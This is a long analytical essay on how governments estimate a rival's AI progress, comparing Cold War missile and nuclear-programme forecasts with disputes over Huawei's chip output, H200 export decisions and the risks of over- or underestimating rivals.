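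Wohlstetter thought that the embarrassment of the missile gap had pushed forecasters from overestimating Soviet missile forces to underestimating them. They also assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to destroy some American cities, a theory popular among American strategists. In 1965, when the Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said there was no sign that it was trying to match the American force. Analysts later read pauses in construction as signs that the programme was ending. Wohlstetter found no evidence that forecasters learned from their errors.

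The writers Wohlstetter attacked could reply that his 51 forecasts were closer to one large mistake than to 51 small ones, because most depended on the same assumption about the same buildup. The forecasts also began in 1962, so they left out the overestimates of the missile gap. And Wohlstetter counted only launchers and bombers, which left out missile defenses. According to Garthoff, the agencies said in the late 1960s that the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for shooting down incoming missiles. It built one such system, around Moscow, and accepted a treaty limit of 100 launchers. These objections weaken any claim that governments usually underestimate rivals, but Wohlstetter did not make that claim. He wrote that officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate "and sometimes even get it right".

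### Missile accuracy, Team B and the SS-19

By the early 1970s the agencies could count Soviet missiles well, but they had much more difficulty estimating the missiles' accuracy, which determined whether one could destroy an American missile in its underground silo. An outsider might track a test warhead to the ground without knowing exactly where the crew had aimed it. In another *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the Office of the Historian, this one from the missile-gap years, analysts admitted that their accuracy data were "far from exact" and relied heavily on analogy with American missiles. An analyst who assumes that a rival laboratory has the algorithmic efficiency of a familiar American one is relying on a similar analogy.

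The similarity extends to the mathematics. Let c be the median miss distance, r the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo, and n the number of warheads fired at it. If every warhead works and the misses are independent, the chance that the silo survives is

0.5^(n × r² / c²)

The formula multiplies the number of warheads, n, by a term for accuracy, just as E = C × A multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency. An outsider who knows n exactly can still be badly wrong about the result. Before 1976, American agencies estimated that the first Soviet missiles with several separately aimed warheads had a median miss of about 470 metres. They later generally assumed about 400 metres, and thought the next generation might reach 280. The table applies the formula to these figures, assuming r is 300 metres.

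| Median miss | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | How many 470-metre warheads 1,000 of these are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 470 metres | 25% | 1,000 |
| 400 metres | 32% | 1,380 |
| 280 metres | 55% | 2,820 |

A change that no satellite could photograph might therefore be worth nearly as much as tripling the number of warheads.

The move from 470 to 400 metres followed a challenge from outside experts. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, let panels of them, known as Team B, use the agencies' secret evidence to write competing estimates. One panel examined missile accuracy and another Soviet air defences. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims. It concluded that the agencies had underestimated the threat because they assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. One of its members, the former senior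 official Paul Nitze, had worried since 1975 that the Soviet Union would build enough of its largest missile, the SS-18, to destroy every American Minuteman missile, according to *The Nitze Scenario*.

Team B had reason to complain, because the agencies' ICBM forecasts had been too low for years. Garthoff agrees with Team B that analysts projected American thinking onto Soviet planners, although he thinks this also made them overestimate long-range bombers. But Team B made large errors of its own. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. Some of its reasoning also meant that failing to find a weapon could never lower an estimate. When it found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without sound, it suggested that the navy might have secretly deployed a way to do so.

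Garthoff calls the fear of an attack on American silos, which peaked in the late 1970s and early 1980s, "the second missile gap". In 1985 the agencies revised part of the evidence for it. Gordon, in *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19*, reported that key intelligence officials no longer believed the SS-19 was accurate enough to threaten American silos in a first strike. Another press report, *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat*, noted that the missile's supposed accuracy had been an important argument for building the MX, a new American missile. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency dissented and kept its earlier figure. Some officials played down the change because they still thought the SS-18 could destroy silos.

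By then the SS-19 had been in service for about ten years, and the agencies still disagreed about its accuracy, even though satellites could count its silos as builders finished them. Wohlstetter's results and the missile gap show how well visible construction supports a forecast, but the SS-19 is a better guide to hidden algorithms. The analysts who revised their SS-19 figure concluded that they had overestimated the rival.

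One case cannot establish a rule, and in the 1940s a similar reliance on the American example led analysts to expect a Soviet bomb later than it came. The direction of the error depended on whether analysts saw the rival as a backward imitator or as an equal preparing for war.

### Nuclear programmes in other countries

The Soviet record alone can't show whether American analysts treat other countries differently. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery compared American estimates of several countries' nuclear weapons programmes. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), called the record "uneven", with analysts overestimating some countries' progress and underestimating others'. He published the finished study with Adam Mount as *Misestimation* in 2014.

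Before the 2003 war, most American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery saw this error as part of a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. The record could still be uneven, with overestimates more common but some programmes coming as a surprise.

Analysts have overestimated how many countries would build nuclear weapons partly because they focused on capability. Many countries have the scientists, reactors and money to build a bomb, but few have decided to. The equivalent mistake for AI would be to assume that a country with enough chips for a very large training run will carry one out. Better information about intentions would not always prevent these errors, because leaders change their minds and analysts misread them.

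Rivals also sometimes advance faster than officials expect. According to a report discussed in Good Authority, American officials told President Trump he would have at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles in July 2017, within six months of his inauguration.

American assessments may also have become more accurate with practice. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* scores testable assessments country by country and examines several explanations for their improvement. Analysts have had decades to learn what a secret nuclear reactor or enrichment plant looks like, but nobody has comparable experience of secret advances in AI.

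### Where the parallel with AI breaks down

Unlike the Soviet organisations that built missiles, Chinese AI companies have customers to win over, so they publish papers, sell access to their models and in many cases release the models themselves. American analysts could never test-fire an SS-19 at a target they chose, but CAISI has run its own tests on DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models. The accuracy problem therefore applies mainly to models that companies keep internal and to military systems built on them.

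Commercial developers also make the rival's intentions harder to summarise. A small group of Soviet leaders decided how many missiles to build, and most of the largest American errors came from misjudging that decision. Several Chinese companies each decide what to train, and the government influences but does not fully control them. An error about one company's plans matters less when the others have different plans, although Beijing could change this by concentrating chips in a national project.

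Frequent model releases let analysts correct their estimates sooner. Analysts who predicted in 1957 that there would be up to 500 Soviet missiles by 1961 did not have to abandon the forecast for nearly four years, while official testers corrected the first claims about Kimi K3 within a week. But testers can only check the models a company releases. If a rival stopped releasing its best models, analysts would be in a position like that of 1960, before they had reconnaissance satellites.

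AI also changes much faster than missiles did. Missile builders needed about a year and a half to finish a launcher, which gave satellites time to find it. A new data centre gives similar warning of more compute, but a better training method can spread through a company in weeks without any construction. The agencies took ten years to revise their figure for the SS-19, and the correction was still useful because the missile was still in service. If they took even two years to correct an estimate of a rival's algorithms, the models would be obsolete and the error would already have affected decisions.

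## Who supplies the estimates, and what they stand to gain

During the missile gap, the highest estimates of the Soviet force came from the US Air Force, which would have run much of any American response. But the government gathered most of the evidence itself, with aircraft, satellites and spies. In AI, private companies hold much of the evidence. Nvidia knows what its Chinese customers order. American developers know how good their unreleased models are and can see when someone tries to copy them. Chinese companies know what they spent and which training runs failed.

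Officials often have to get this information from companies that will gain or lose from what the officials decide next. Before R1, officials heard from OpenAI how large its lead was, and after R1, according to Fist, they relied on DeepSeek's account of its own model. Companies can influence an estimate without lying, by choosing which facts to bring, which research to quote and what to compare. An official with no independent data may not notice what they left out.

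### Which estimate suits whom

| Supplier | Estimate that helps it | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| American chip sellers | Chinese chips are nearly as good as American ones | Permission to sell in China, because a ban would seem to achieve little |
| American model developers | Chinese models are close behind | Lighter rules at home, public support, or tighter limits on a competitor's chips |
| Supporters of export controls | Chinese chips are weak, and the controls keep them weak | Continued or stricter controls |
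| Chinese companies | Strong in front of customers, weak in front of foreign regulators | Sales at home and fewer restrictions abroad |

Supporters of export controls want the controls to appear effective, but they also need China to seem dangerous enough to restrict. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire, argues both that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia and that large sales of American chips would let Chinese laboratories close the gap with American models. The two claims are compatible, since the first is about the chips China makes and the second is about what its developers could do with better ones. McGuire helped design the controls as a national security official, so he also has a record to defend.

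Huawei could benefit from making its chips seem strong, to attract Chinese customers, or weak, to discourage Washington from acting against its suppliers. It has marketed the CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, as a competitor to Nvidia's best systems. But in June 2025 Chinese state media quoted its chief executive as saying that the United States was exaggerating Huawei's chip achievements.

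In late November 2026 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, who said the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". In the same article, the newspaper praised Chinese chips and said some companies were turning to them. Xiang's admission is more credible than a boast would be, but it also supports Beijing's message that China wants practical, affordable AI rather than a race to build the most advanced models.

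### How many chips could Huawei make?

These interests conflicted in a dispute over how many AI chips Huawei would make in 2025. In early June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate Appropriations Committee that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year. Bloomberg treated the figure as clear evidence that export controls were slowing China, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). That interpretation suited the Commerce Department, which runs the controls.

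It was unclear which chips Lutnick had counted. On June 12 a member of a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, whether the figure was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered only Huawei. As Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, Kessler replied that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000", the same number Lutnick had given. He also warned lawmakers not to take "too much comfort" from it, because China was "catching up quickly". He probably would have left out that warning if he had only wanted to advertise the success of the controls.

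If MERICS was right that Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips in 2024, the figure implied that its sales of those chips would not grow.

That year Nvidia gave the administration a much higher estimate. The Wire China, which reviewed Nvidia's report, writes that Nvidia expected Huawei to sell 1 million AI chips in 2025, after selling between 200,000 and 450,000 in 2024. Nvidia also predicted that by the end of 2026 SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, would have made more than 700,000 Ascend 910Cs, and that by 2027 it would be making several million of the older 910B.

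Nvidia's report contained no new modelling of Huawei's output and drew its figures from CSIS, SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Morgan Stanley and others. Nvidia's influence therefore came less from secret knowledge than from its choice of public estimates and its access to the people who read them. The report warned that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand", but it did not say when or compare the performance of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips.

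McGuire supplied the missing comparison between Huawei's and Nvidia's output in December 2025. He assumed that Nvidia had made 4.5 million AI chips that year, in line with a statement by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. His central estimate for Huawei was 400,000 Ascend 910Cs, at the top of the published range, which he then doubled to 800,000 to test whether his conclusion still held. Huawei would then have made about 18 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, but Nvidia's were on average more than three times as powerful, so Huawei's total processing power came to 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's.

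The 800,000 figure was almost exactly right. The research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei produced 800,000. The table lists the competing figures, and its last column uses McGuire's ratio to convert each one into a share of Nvidia's processing power for the year.

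| Source | What it counted | Chips in 2025 | Share of Nvidia's processing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick and Kessler, June 2025 | Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips | 200,000 at most | 1.3% |
| McGuire, central case | Ascend 910Cs produced | 400,000 | 2.7% |
| McGuire, high case | Ascend 910Cs produced | 800,000 | 5.3% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ascend chips produced | 800,000 | 5.3% |
| IDC, 2026 | Huawei AI chips shipped | 812,000 | 5.4% |
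| Nvidia, 2025 | Huawei AI chips sold | 1 million | 6.6% |

Nvidia's forecast was about 25% too high, while the Commerce Department's ceiling was only a quarter of the later counts. But the department may have been counting only chips that Huawei could make entirely in China. In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) described his figure as the number of Ascend chips Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". Many of the chips Huawei shipped in 2025 contained foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei had bought the processors through a shell company, in violation of export controls, and had stockpiled the memory before the United States restricted it.

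Lutnick and Kessler may therefore have been right about what Chinese factories could produce, but led lawmakers to greatly underestimate how many chips Chinese developers would receive. McGuire writes that no outsider knows how many Ascend chips came entirely from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's reliance on foreign parts still matters for forecasts. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce just under 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but only about 1 per cent a year through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

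The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 (a die is one piece of silicon, and a 910C contains two), but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it was short of memory. Someone could quote the first number to argue that Huawei was a giant, or the second to argue that the controls worked.

Nvidia's use of the stockpile shows the same problem. It cited a Reuters report that Huawei held between 2 million and 3 million AI chips from TSMC. McGuire describes nearly 3 million dies, enough for at most 1.5 million 910C chips. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, told The Wire China that the stockpile undermined Nvidia's argument, because Huawei would not have needed TSMC if it could have made that many chips at home. He compared the stockpile with the more than 60 million equivalent chips he expected the United States to produce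 in 2025 and 2026.

The fivefold disagreement between Nvidia and the Commerce Department barely affects the comparison with Nvidia, since Huawei's share is small either way. It matters more for estimates of China's own compute. On paper, a 910C has about 80 per cent of the processing power of an H100, so the difference between 200,000 and 1 million chips equals about 640,000 H100s, a third of the 1.9 million H100 equivalents Epoch estimated for all of China at the end of 2025. At the pace of progress used earlier to convert compute into time, an error of that size corresponds to a little under two months.

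All of this concerned hardware, the part of a rival's programme that outsiders are supposed to see best. The suppliers' estimates for a company that publishes its product plans differed by a factor of five, and the suppliers were partly counting different things without saying so.

### The decision to sell the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 per cent surcharge, as Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best Nvidia chip China could buy until then. McGuire calculated that sales of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028.

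Trump decided that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China carried little risk because Huawei already offered systems that performed about as well, according to one unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). White House officials had judged Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 equal to the NVL72, a system built from 72 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025). They also expected Huawei's capacity to produce its 910C chip to reach "a few million" in 2026.

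Four days after the announcement, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, challenged this reasoning in another letter to Lutnick. He accepted that the CloudMatrix beat the NVL72 on a test of single systems, but pointed out that it used more than five times as many chips. He argued that the relevant measure was each country's total computing power. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 comparable ones. The officials' test may have been accurate, but they seem to have judged a whole industry by one impressive machine.

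The forecast of a few million 910Cs also looks much too high. Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is 430,000 910Cs, out of 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds. If the reports are right, the same administration told Congress that Huawei could make very few chips and, within six months, approved sales on the assumption that Huawei would soon make a great many.

The Wire China writes that Nvidia's pitch worked. The timing is consistent with that, since Huang discussed export controls with Trump on December 3. But the evidence that Nvidia shaped the estimate is weaker than the evidence that it wanted the decision. Nvidia's figure for SMIC's output of 910Cs by the end of 2026 was just over 700,000, well below the few million that officials reportedly expected. The officials may have added the TSMC stockpile, confused the 910C with the 910B, or used another source.

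The administration also had reasons that did not depend on Huawei's strength. It would collect a share of the revenue, and Trump said Xi had responded favourably. A White House spokesman told Bloomberg the administration wanted to secure "the dominance of the American tech stack", according to Tom's Hardware. David Sacks, then the AI czar, argued that American chips would discourage Chinese companies from trying so hard to catch up. Officials could have chosen the policy for these reasons and then welcomed an assessment that made it look safe. Moolenaar asked Lutnick for a briefing, by January 15, 2026, on the evidence behind the decision.

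Sacks's argument worked only if Beijing wanted the chips. Within days of the announcement he said China was "rejecting our chips", as Bloomberg reported in *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). In January the Commerce Department issued rules that capped sales to China at half the number sold to American customers and barred military use. The same week Chinese customs authorities told their agents not to let the H200 in, according to a Reuters report carried by Telegraph India. In August Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government was still restricting some sales. So even with a perfect count of Huawei's chips, Washington would not have known how China would respond to the offer.

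Opponents of the sales also used figures that favoured their case. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, said that Nvidia had sold "nearly a million advanced chips to China" (Hendrix, 2026, in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The month before, a House committee had revealed that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for shipment. If that was Warren's source, she was counting approvals as sales, and China had blocked some of the approved shipments.

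### What Anthropic and Nvidia ask for

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, gives Washington the opposite advice from Nvidia. In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that selling no chips to China was the right strategy, because the Chinese were "determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another" and sales would give them a "big boost" in the meantime. According to The Korea Times's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang told lawmakers in December that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry. He said the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China".

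Huang's case is strongest if Chinese chipmakers can soon replace Nvidia, and Amodei's is strongest if they will need many years. Amodei also has a reason to stress how good Chinese models are. An official who heard only one of them could come away with a fairly consistent but incomplete view of China.

The record since then supports parts of both arguments. Beijing turned away the H200 when it could have had it, which fits Amodei's claim that China would pursue its own chips whatever Washington sold. Huang could reply that Beijing had learned from years of American restrictions not to depend on Nvidia. McGuire offers a third explanation for China's earlier refusal of the H20, that Beijing was bargaining for something better.

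Huang has also said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero after the controls began, but IDC found that Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million AI cards in China in 2025, or 55 per cent of the market. He may have meant a later date or only the most advanced chips, but an official who accepted "zero" as a description of 2025 would have missed more than half of the AI cards shipped in China that year.

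### Advice that passes through the seller

Nvidia also passed Chinese companies' views to the American government. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of testimony that Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, gave in December 2026, the Commerce Department shared its planned conditions for H200 sales with Nvidia early that year. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies to comment, and Teter relayed their edits to American agencies on a call that Kessler had asked him to join. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* adds that nobody has established whether the department adopted any of the edits. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but these comments came from the buyers whose use of the chips worried Washington.

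Jensen Huang's access to officials came under scrutiny in November 2026, after reports that he had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, and that she had been in contact with China's Ministry of State Security. American agencies agree on the facts but interpret them differently. According to Reuters, the FBI assesses that the intelligence does not show her to be a Chinese officer or asset. The CIA has found no clear sign that she passed on sensitive information but has left the question open, and a classified memo by Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, reportedly indicated that the ministry had recruited her. Reuters also found that the agencies had not formally debated their differences. China denies that she is a spy, and Jensen Huang told senators that he had not believed she was one and had never given her confidential information, according to Global Times'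 *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). For estimates of Chinese AI, the affair matters only as a reason to check Nvidia's advice against other sources, and no public evidence connects it to the forecasts of Huawei's output.

### When an interested source is right

In December 2025 Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, skipped a meeting with Huang, saying he did not consider him "an objective, credible source" on chip sales, as AP reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). Kennedy had good reason to distrust Huang's conclusion, but Nvidia's forecast of Huawei's sales was closer to the later counts than the government's figure was.

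The point can be put as a calculation. Let p be the probability that an official gives to a claim, such as "Huawei will sell a million chips", before hearing it from a company that benefits if officials believe it. Assume the company would certainly make the claim if it were true, and let b be the chance that it would make the claim even if it were false. After hearing it, the official should believe it with probability

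p / [p + b(1 − p)]

| Chance the company would say it anyway (b) | Official's belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 10% | 81% |

If the company would say the same thing whatever the truth, its statement carries no information, and the official's belief should stay at 30 per cent rather than fall. It is also a mistake to assume that Huawei must be weak because Nvidia calls it strong, though in June 2025 the government's figure of 200,000 would have seemed to support that assumption.

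By the same formula, admissions carry more weight than sales pitches. According to Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, Huang acknowledged in closed House testimony that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, which he had previously denied (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). Meeks added that Huang did not specifically say the chips were Nvidia's. A seller has little reason to admit to diversion unless it happened, so b is small.

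Nvidia's report was also easier to check because the company named its sources. An official could read the research by SemiAnalysis and CSIS directly and judge it without relying on Nvidia. But officials risked counting that research twice, once on its own and again as Nvidia's opinion.

Nvidia's critics also had interests. McGuire helped write the controls, and Gregory Allen, who told The Wire China that Nvidia was trying to "scare U.S. policymakers", supports them. But Allen's main objection, that having many chips does not make a company competitive, rests on published specifications. Epoch later reached much the same result as McGuire about Huawei's share of computing power. Where Nvidia misled, it mainly left out performance, which anyone with the two companies' product plans could add.

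Incentives could become stronger if estimates set policy automatically. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP proposed that the Commerce Department base its annual limit on chip sales to China on an intelligence assessment of what China could make for itself. Under such a rule, a higher estimate of what Huawei could make would probably allow Nvidia to sell better chips. Every supplier would have a direct stake in the estimate, including the companies whose data analysts would need to produce it.

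Shipment counts eventually corrected both sides in the Huawei dispute. IDC could count the chips that had been sold, and its figures became public in April 2026, less than ten months after Kessler testified. Claims about methods have no such check. Only Anthropic can examine the logs behind its count of 16 million conversations that it linked to Chinese distillation, and only the Chinese developers know how much the copying helped them. Officials who want to know how efficient Chinese methods are have to rely on these companies, which all have an interest in the answer.

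## Which error is more dangerous

Everyone who estimates a rival's AI progress either lacks good information or has a stake in the answer, so governments will have to act on figures that may be wrong. They can at least ask whether underestimating or overestimating a rival would hurt them more. Underestimating a rival can leave a government complacent, overconfident in a confrontation and prone to panic when it learns the truth. Overestimating a rival can push a government to race, to cut work on safety and, at worst, to attack.

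One error can also lead to the other. After Sputnik, American forecasts of Soviet missiles jumped from nearly right to far too high. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) lists among recent failures of judgement underestimating the risk of terrorism before 2001 and overestimating, in 2003, the chance that Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Fear of missing another threat probably contributed to the later mistake. If so, the harm from an underestimate includes the harm from any overestimate it leads to.

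### Present strength and future growth

A government can misjudge how strong a rival is now or how strong it will become, and the consequences differ.

| Estimate | Of the rival's present strength | Of the rival's future growth |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Starts or prolongs a confrontation it may lose | Prepares too late |
| Too high | Concedes more than it needs to, or arms too much | Races, or attacks before the rival grows stronger |

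James Fearon's article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why errors about present strength matter. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 100. A would win a war 70 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 10 to the destruction whoever won. War is then worth 60 to A (0.7 × 100 − 10) and 20 to B (0.3 × 100 − 10), so both do better with any settlement that gives A between 60 and 80.

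If A underestimates B and puts its own chance of winning at 95 per cent, it will refuse anything below 85, while B, which knows the true odds, will concede no more than 80. They cannot agree, although some settlement would be better for both than war. If A overestimates B and puts its own chance at 50 per cent, it will accept as little as 40. A may then concede much more than it needs to, but there is no war.

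The two countries could avoid the mistake by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they don't because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. A weak country gains by bluffing, and a strong one may lose its advantage by proving it. For example, an AI developer that demonstrated a secret training method would help its rival copy it.

This kind of uncertainty is too common to predict war by itself. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke points out that the conditions Fearon describes must also exist among countries that never fight. In the example, the two sides' estimates of A's chance rule out a settlement only if they differ by more than 20 percentage points, the combined cost of fighting. When war would be very costly, as between nuclear powers, even large errors leave room for a settlement.

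Overestimating a rival's present strength discourages an attack, but overestimating its future growth encourages one, because a country may decide to fight while it still has the advantage. Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, summarises this reasoning as "better now than later".

The most dangerous case is therefore a rival that looks weak now but certain to become strong. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, similarly considers a country especially likely to strike if it thinks it can win now, expects its military position to worsen, and sees little chance of a good settlement. He adds that these beliefs may reinforce each other, because leaders who find the future intolerable may exaggerate their chance of winning now to convince themselves that they have a way out.

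American analysts could easily underestimate China's present strength and overestimate how fast that strength will grow. China looks weak if they count its chips, but it looks as if it could soon be strong if they then worry about a secret training method or a working Chinese lithography machine. These errors don't cancel out, because both make acting now look better than waiting.

Officials' existing beliefs affect how they read both vague wording and ambiguous evidence. In 1968 Jervis proposed that the more ambiguous the information, the more decision-makers fit it into the theories they already hold. Evidence about algorithms is much more ambiguous than evidence about data centres.

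Jervis also warns against blaming every war on a mistake. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, he argues, they would have fought sooner and on better terms. Governments badly misjudged military capabilities before the First World War, but Germany might have started a preventive war even without the mistaken faith in a quick offensive, because it believed time was against it.

Jervis thinks states are more likely to overestimate the hostility of other states' intentions than to underestimate it. He quotes Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defence, who argued that if Americans were in doubt about Soviet intentions they should build up their arms, since the worst outcome would be wasted money. Jervis sees this as an example of leaders failing to see how their own measures look to others. American officials made the same mistake in Korea in 1950, when they assumed China would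 not feel threatened by troops advancing towards its border. When China intervened, American leaders took this as proof of unremitting hostility.

Perle's advice fits AI even less well. A government that speeds up AI development because it fears a rival may waste money and lose time for safety work, and the rival may speed up in response.

### When to attack

Suppose a government must choose between attacking a rival's AI programme and waiting. It would lose 100 if the programme succeeded, and 30 if it stopped the programme by attacking. If p is the chance that the programme will succeed, the expected loss from waiting is 100 × p, so the government should attack when p is above 0.3.

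| True chance of success | Estimated chance | Decision | Average cost of that decision | Cost of the right decision | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Attack | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | Wait | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Both estimates are wrong by 0.3, but the needless attack does twice as much harm as the mistaken inaction, because 0.1 is further from the threshold than 0.4 is. An error does no harm if the estimate stays on the same side of the threshold as the true value. For example, a government still waits if it reads 0.1 as 0.25 and still attacks if it reads 0.4 as 0.9.

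On these figures, a government that cared only about avoiding the worst mistake would attack instead. Attacking a programme that would certainly have failed loses 30 needlessly, while ignoring one that will certainly succeed loses 70 more than attacking it would. If retaliation raised the loss from an attack to 60, the worst needless attack would lose 60, and the worst inaction would lose only 40 more than attacking. Which error is more dangerous depends more on how much an attack would lose than on how uncertain the estimate is.

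The example also assumes that an attack always works. If it worked only half the time and otherwise changed nothing, the government should attack only when p is above 0.6. An attack is more likely to fail when the government fears hidden algorithms rather than visible hardware. Bombs or cyber attacks can destroy a data centre, but the rival's engineers will still know the better training method and can use it on other chips.

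A needless attack is also harder to correct than a mistaken wait. Suppose the true chance stays at 0.1, and each year analysts make a new unbiased estimate that is accurate only to within a factor of three in the odds. In any one year, there is about an 11 per cent chance that the estimate is above 0.3. One such estimate is enough to start a war, and if the yearly errors are independent, the chance of at least one in five years is 44 per cent.

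If the true chance is 0.4, the estimate falls below the threshold about a third of the time, but it has less than a 1 per cent chance of doing so five years in a row. Analysts who underestimated the rival could usually correct the error in a later year, unless the rival succeeded first. Real errors tend to persist from year to year, so both figures are too extreme. Even so, unbiased estimates can lead to a needless attack if a government acts as soon as one crosses the threshold.

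### Rivals that can build in secret

The threshold example takes the rival's programme as given. In practice a rival decides whether to start one, partly based on whether outsiders would notice. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models that decision. In the model, if outsiders can always see a rival's military investment, there is no war, because the threat of attack deters the rival from investing. If they can't, the rival may try to present them with a finished weapon, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

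The formulas in Debs and Monteiro's appendix show how much detection matters. The table keeps the costs of 100 and 30 and assumes that a secret programme would cost the rival 20 and bring it 100 if nobody stopped it.

| Chance of detecting a programme | Chance that the rival starts one | Chance of an attack | Share of attacks that hit a rival with no programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 80% | 70% |
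| 50% | 46% | 69% | 47% |
| 70% | 59% | 61% | 23% |
| 80% or more | 0% | 0% | None |

At first, better detection makes the rival more likely to start a programme. An opponent that has good intelligence and sees no programme is less inclined to attack, which gives the rival a better chance of finishing. Better detection still reduces the number of attacks, and greatly reduces the number of mistaken ones. Once detection reaches 80 per cent, a secret programme is no longer worthwhile for the rival, so it doesn't start one and its opponent has no reason to attack.

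No one in this model overestimates a rival. When the opponent sees no sign of a programme, it correctly puts the chance that one exists at 30 per cent, which is exactly its threshold for attacking. Many of its attacks still hit a rival that has no programme, so a record of needless attacks would not prove that a government's estimates were too high.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models proliferation over time. A country developing a nuclear weapon has to master a series of stages, and its opponent only occasionally learns which stage it has reached. The opponent attacks when success seems imminent. Even without news, the opponent grows more suspicious as time passes, because it knows the rival is trying.

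How fast suspicion grows depends on which stage is harder. The figures below assume the rival has a 30 per cent chance each year of completing the first stage, and give the chance that it has secretly reached the second.

| Years without news | If the second stage is slow (10% chance of completion a year) | If the second stage is fast (50% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 18% |
| 3 | 60% | 32% |
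| 5 | 77% | 38% |
| 10 | 94% | 42% |

If the second stage is slow, a rival that still has no weapon after many years is probably stuck there. If it is fast, the rival is probably still working on the first stage, since it would otherwise have finished by now. The same reasoning applies to a silent AI laboratory. If turning a new method into a strong model takes only a few months, a long silence suggests that the laboratory hasn't found such a method.

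Luck decides much of what happens in this model. The rival may succeed sooner than anyone expected, as the Soviet Union did in 1949. News that the programme is still primitive may end a crisis, or the opponent may tire of waiting and attack a programme that was making no progress. Bas and Coe find that better intelligence makes such mistaken wars less likely. But when intelligence starts out poor, a small improvement can persuade the opponent to wait longer, giving the rival more time to succeed. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes that sabotage and better intelligence can both have counterintuitive effects.

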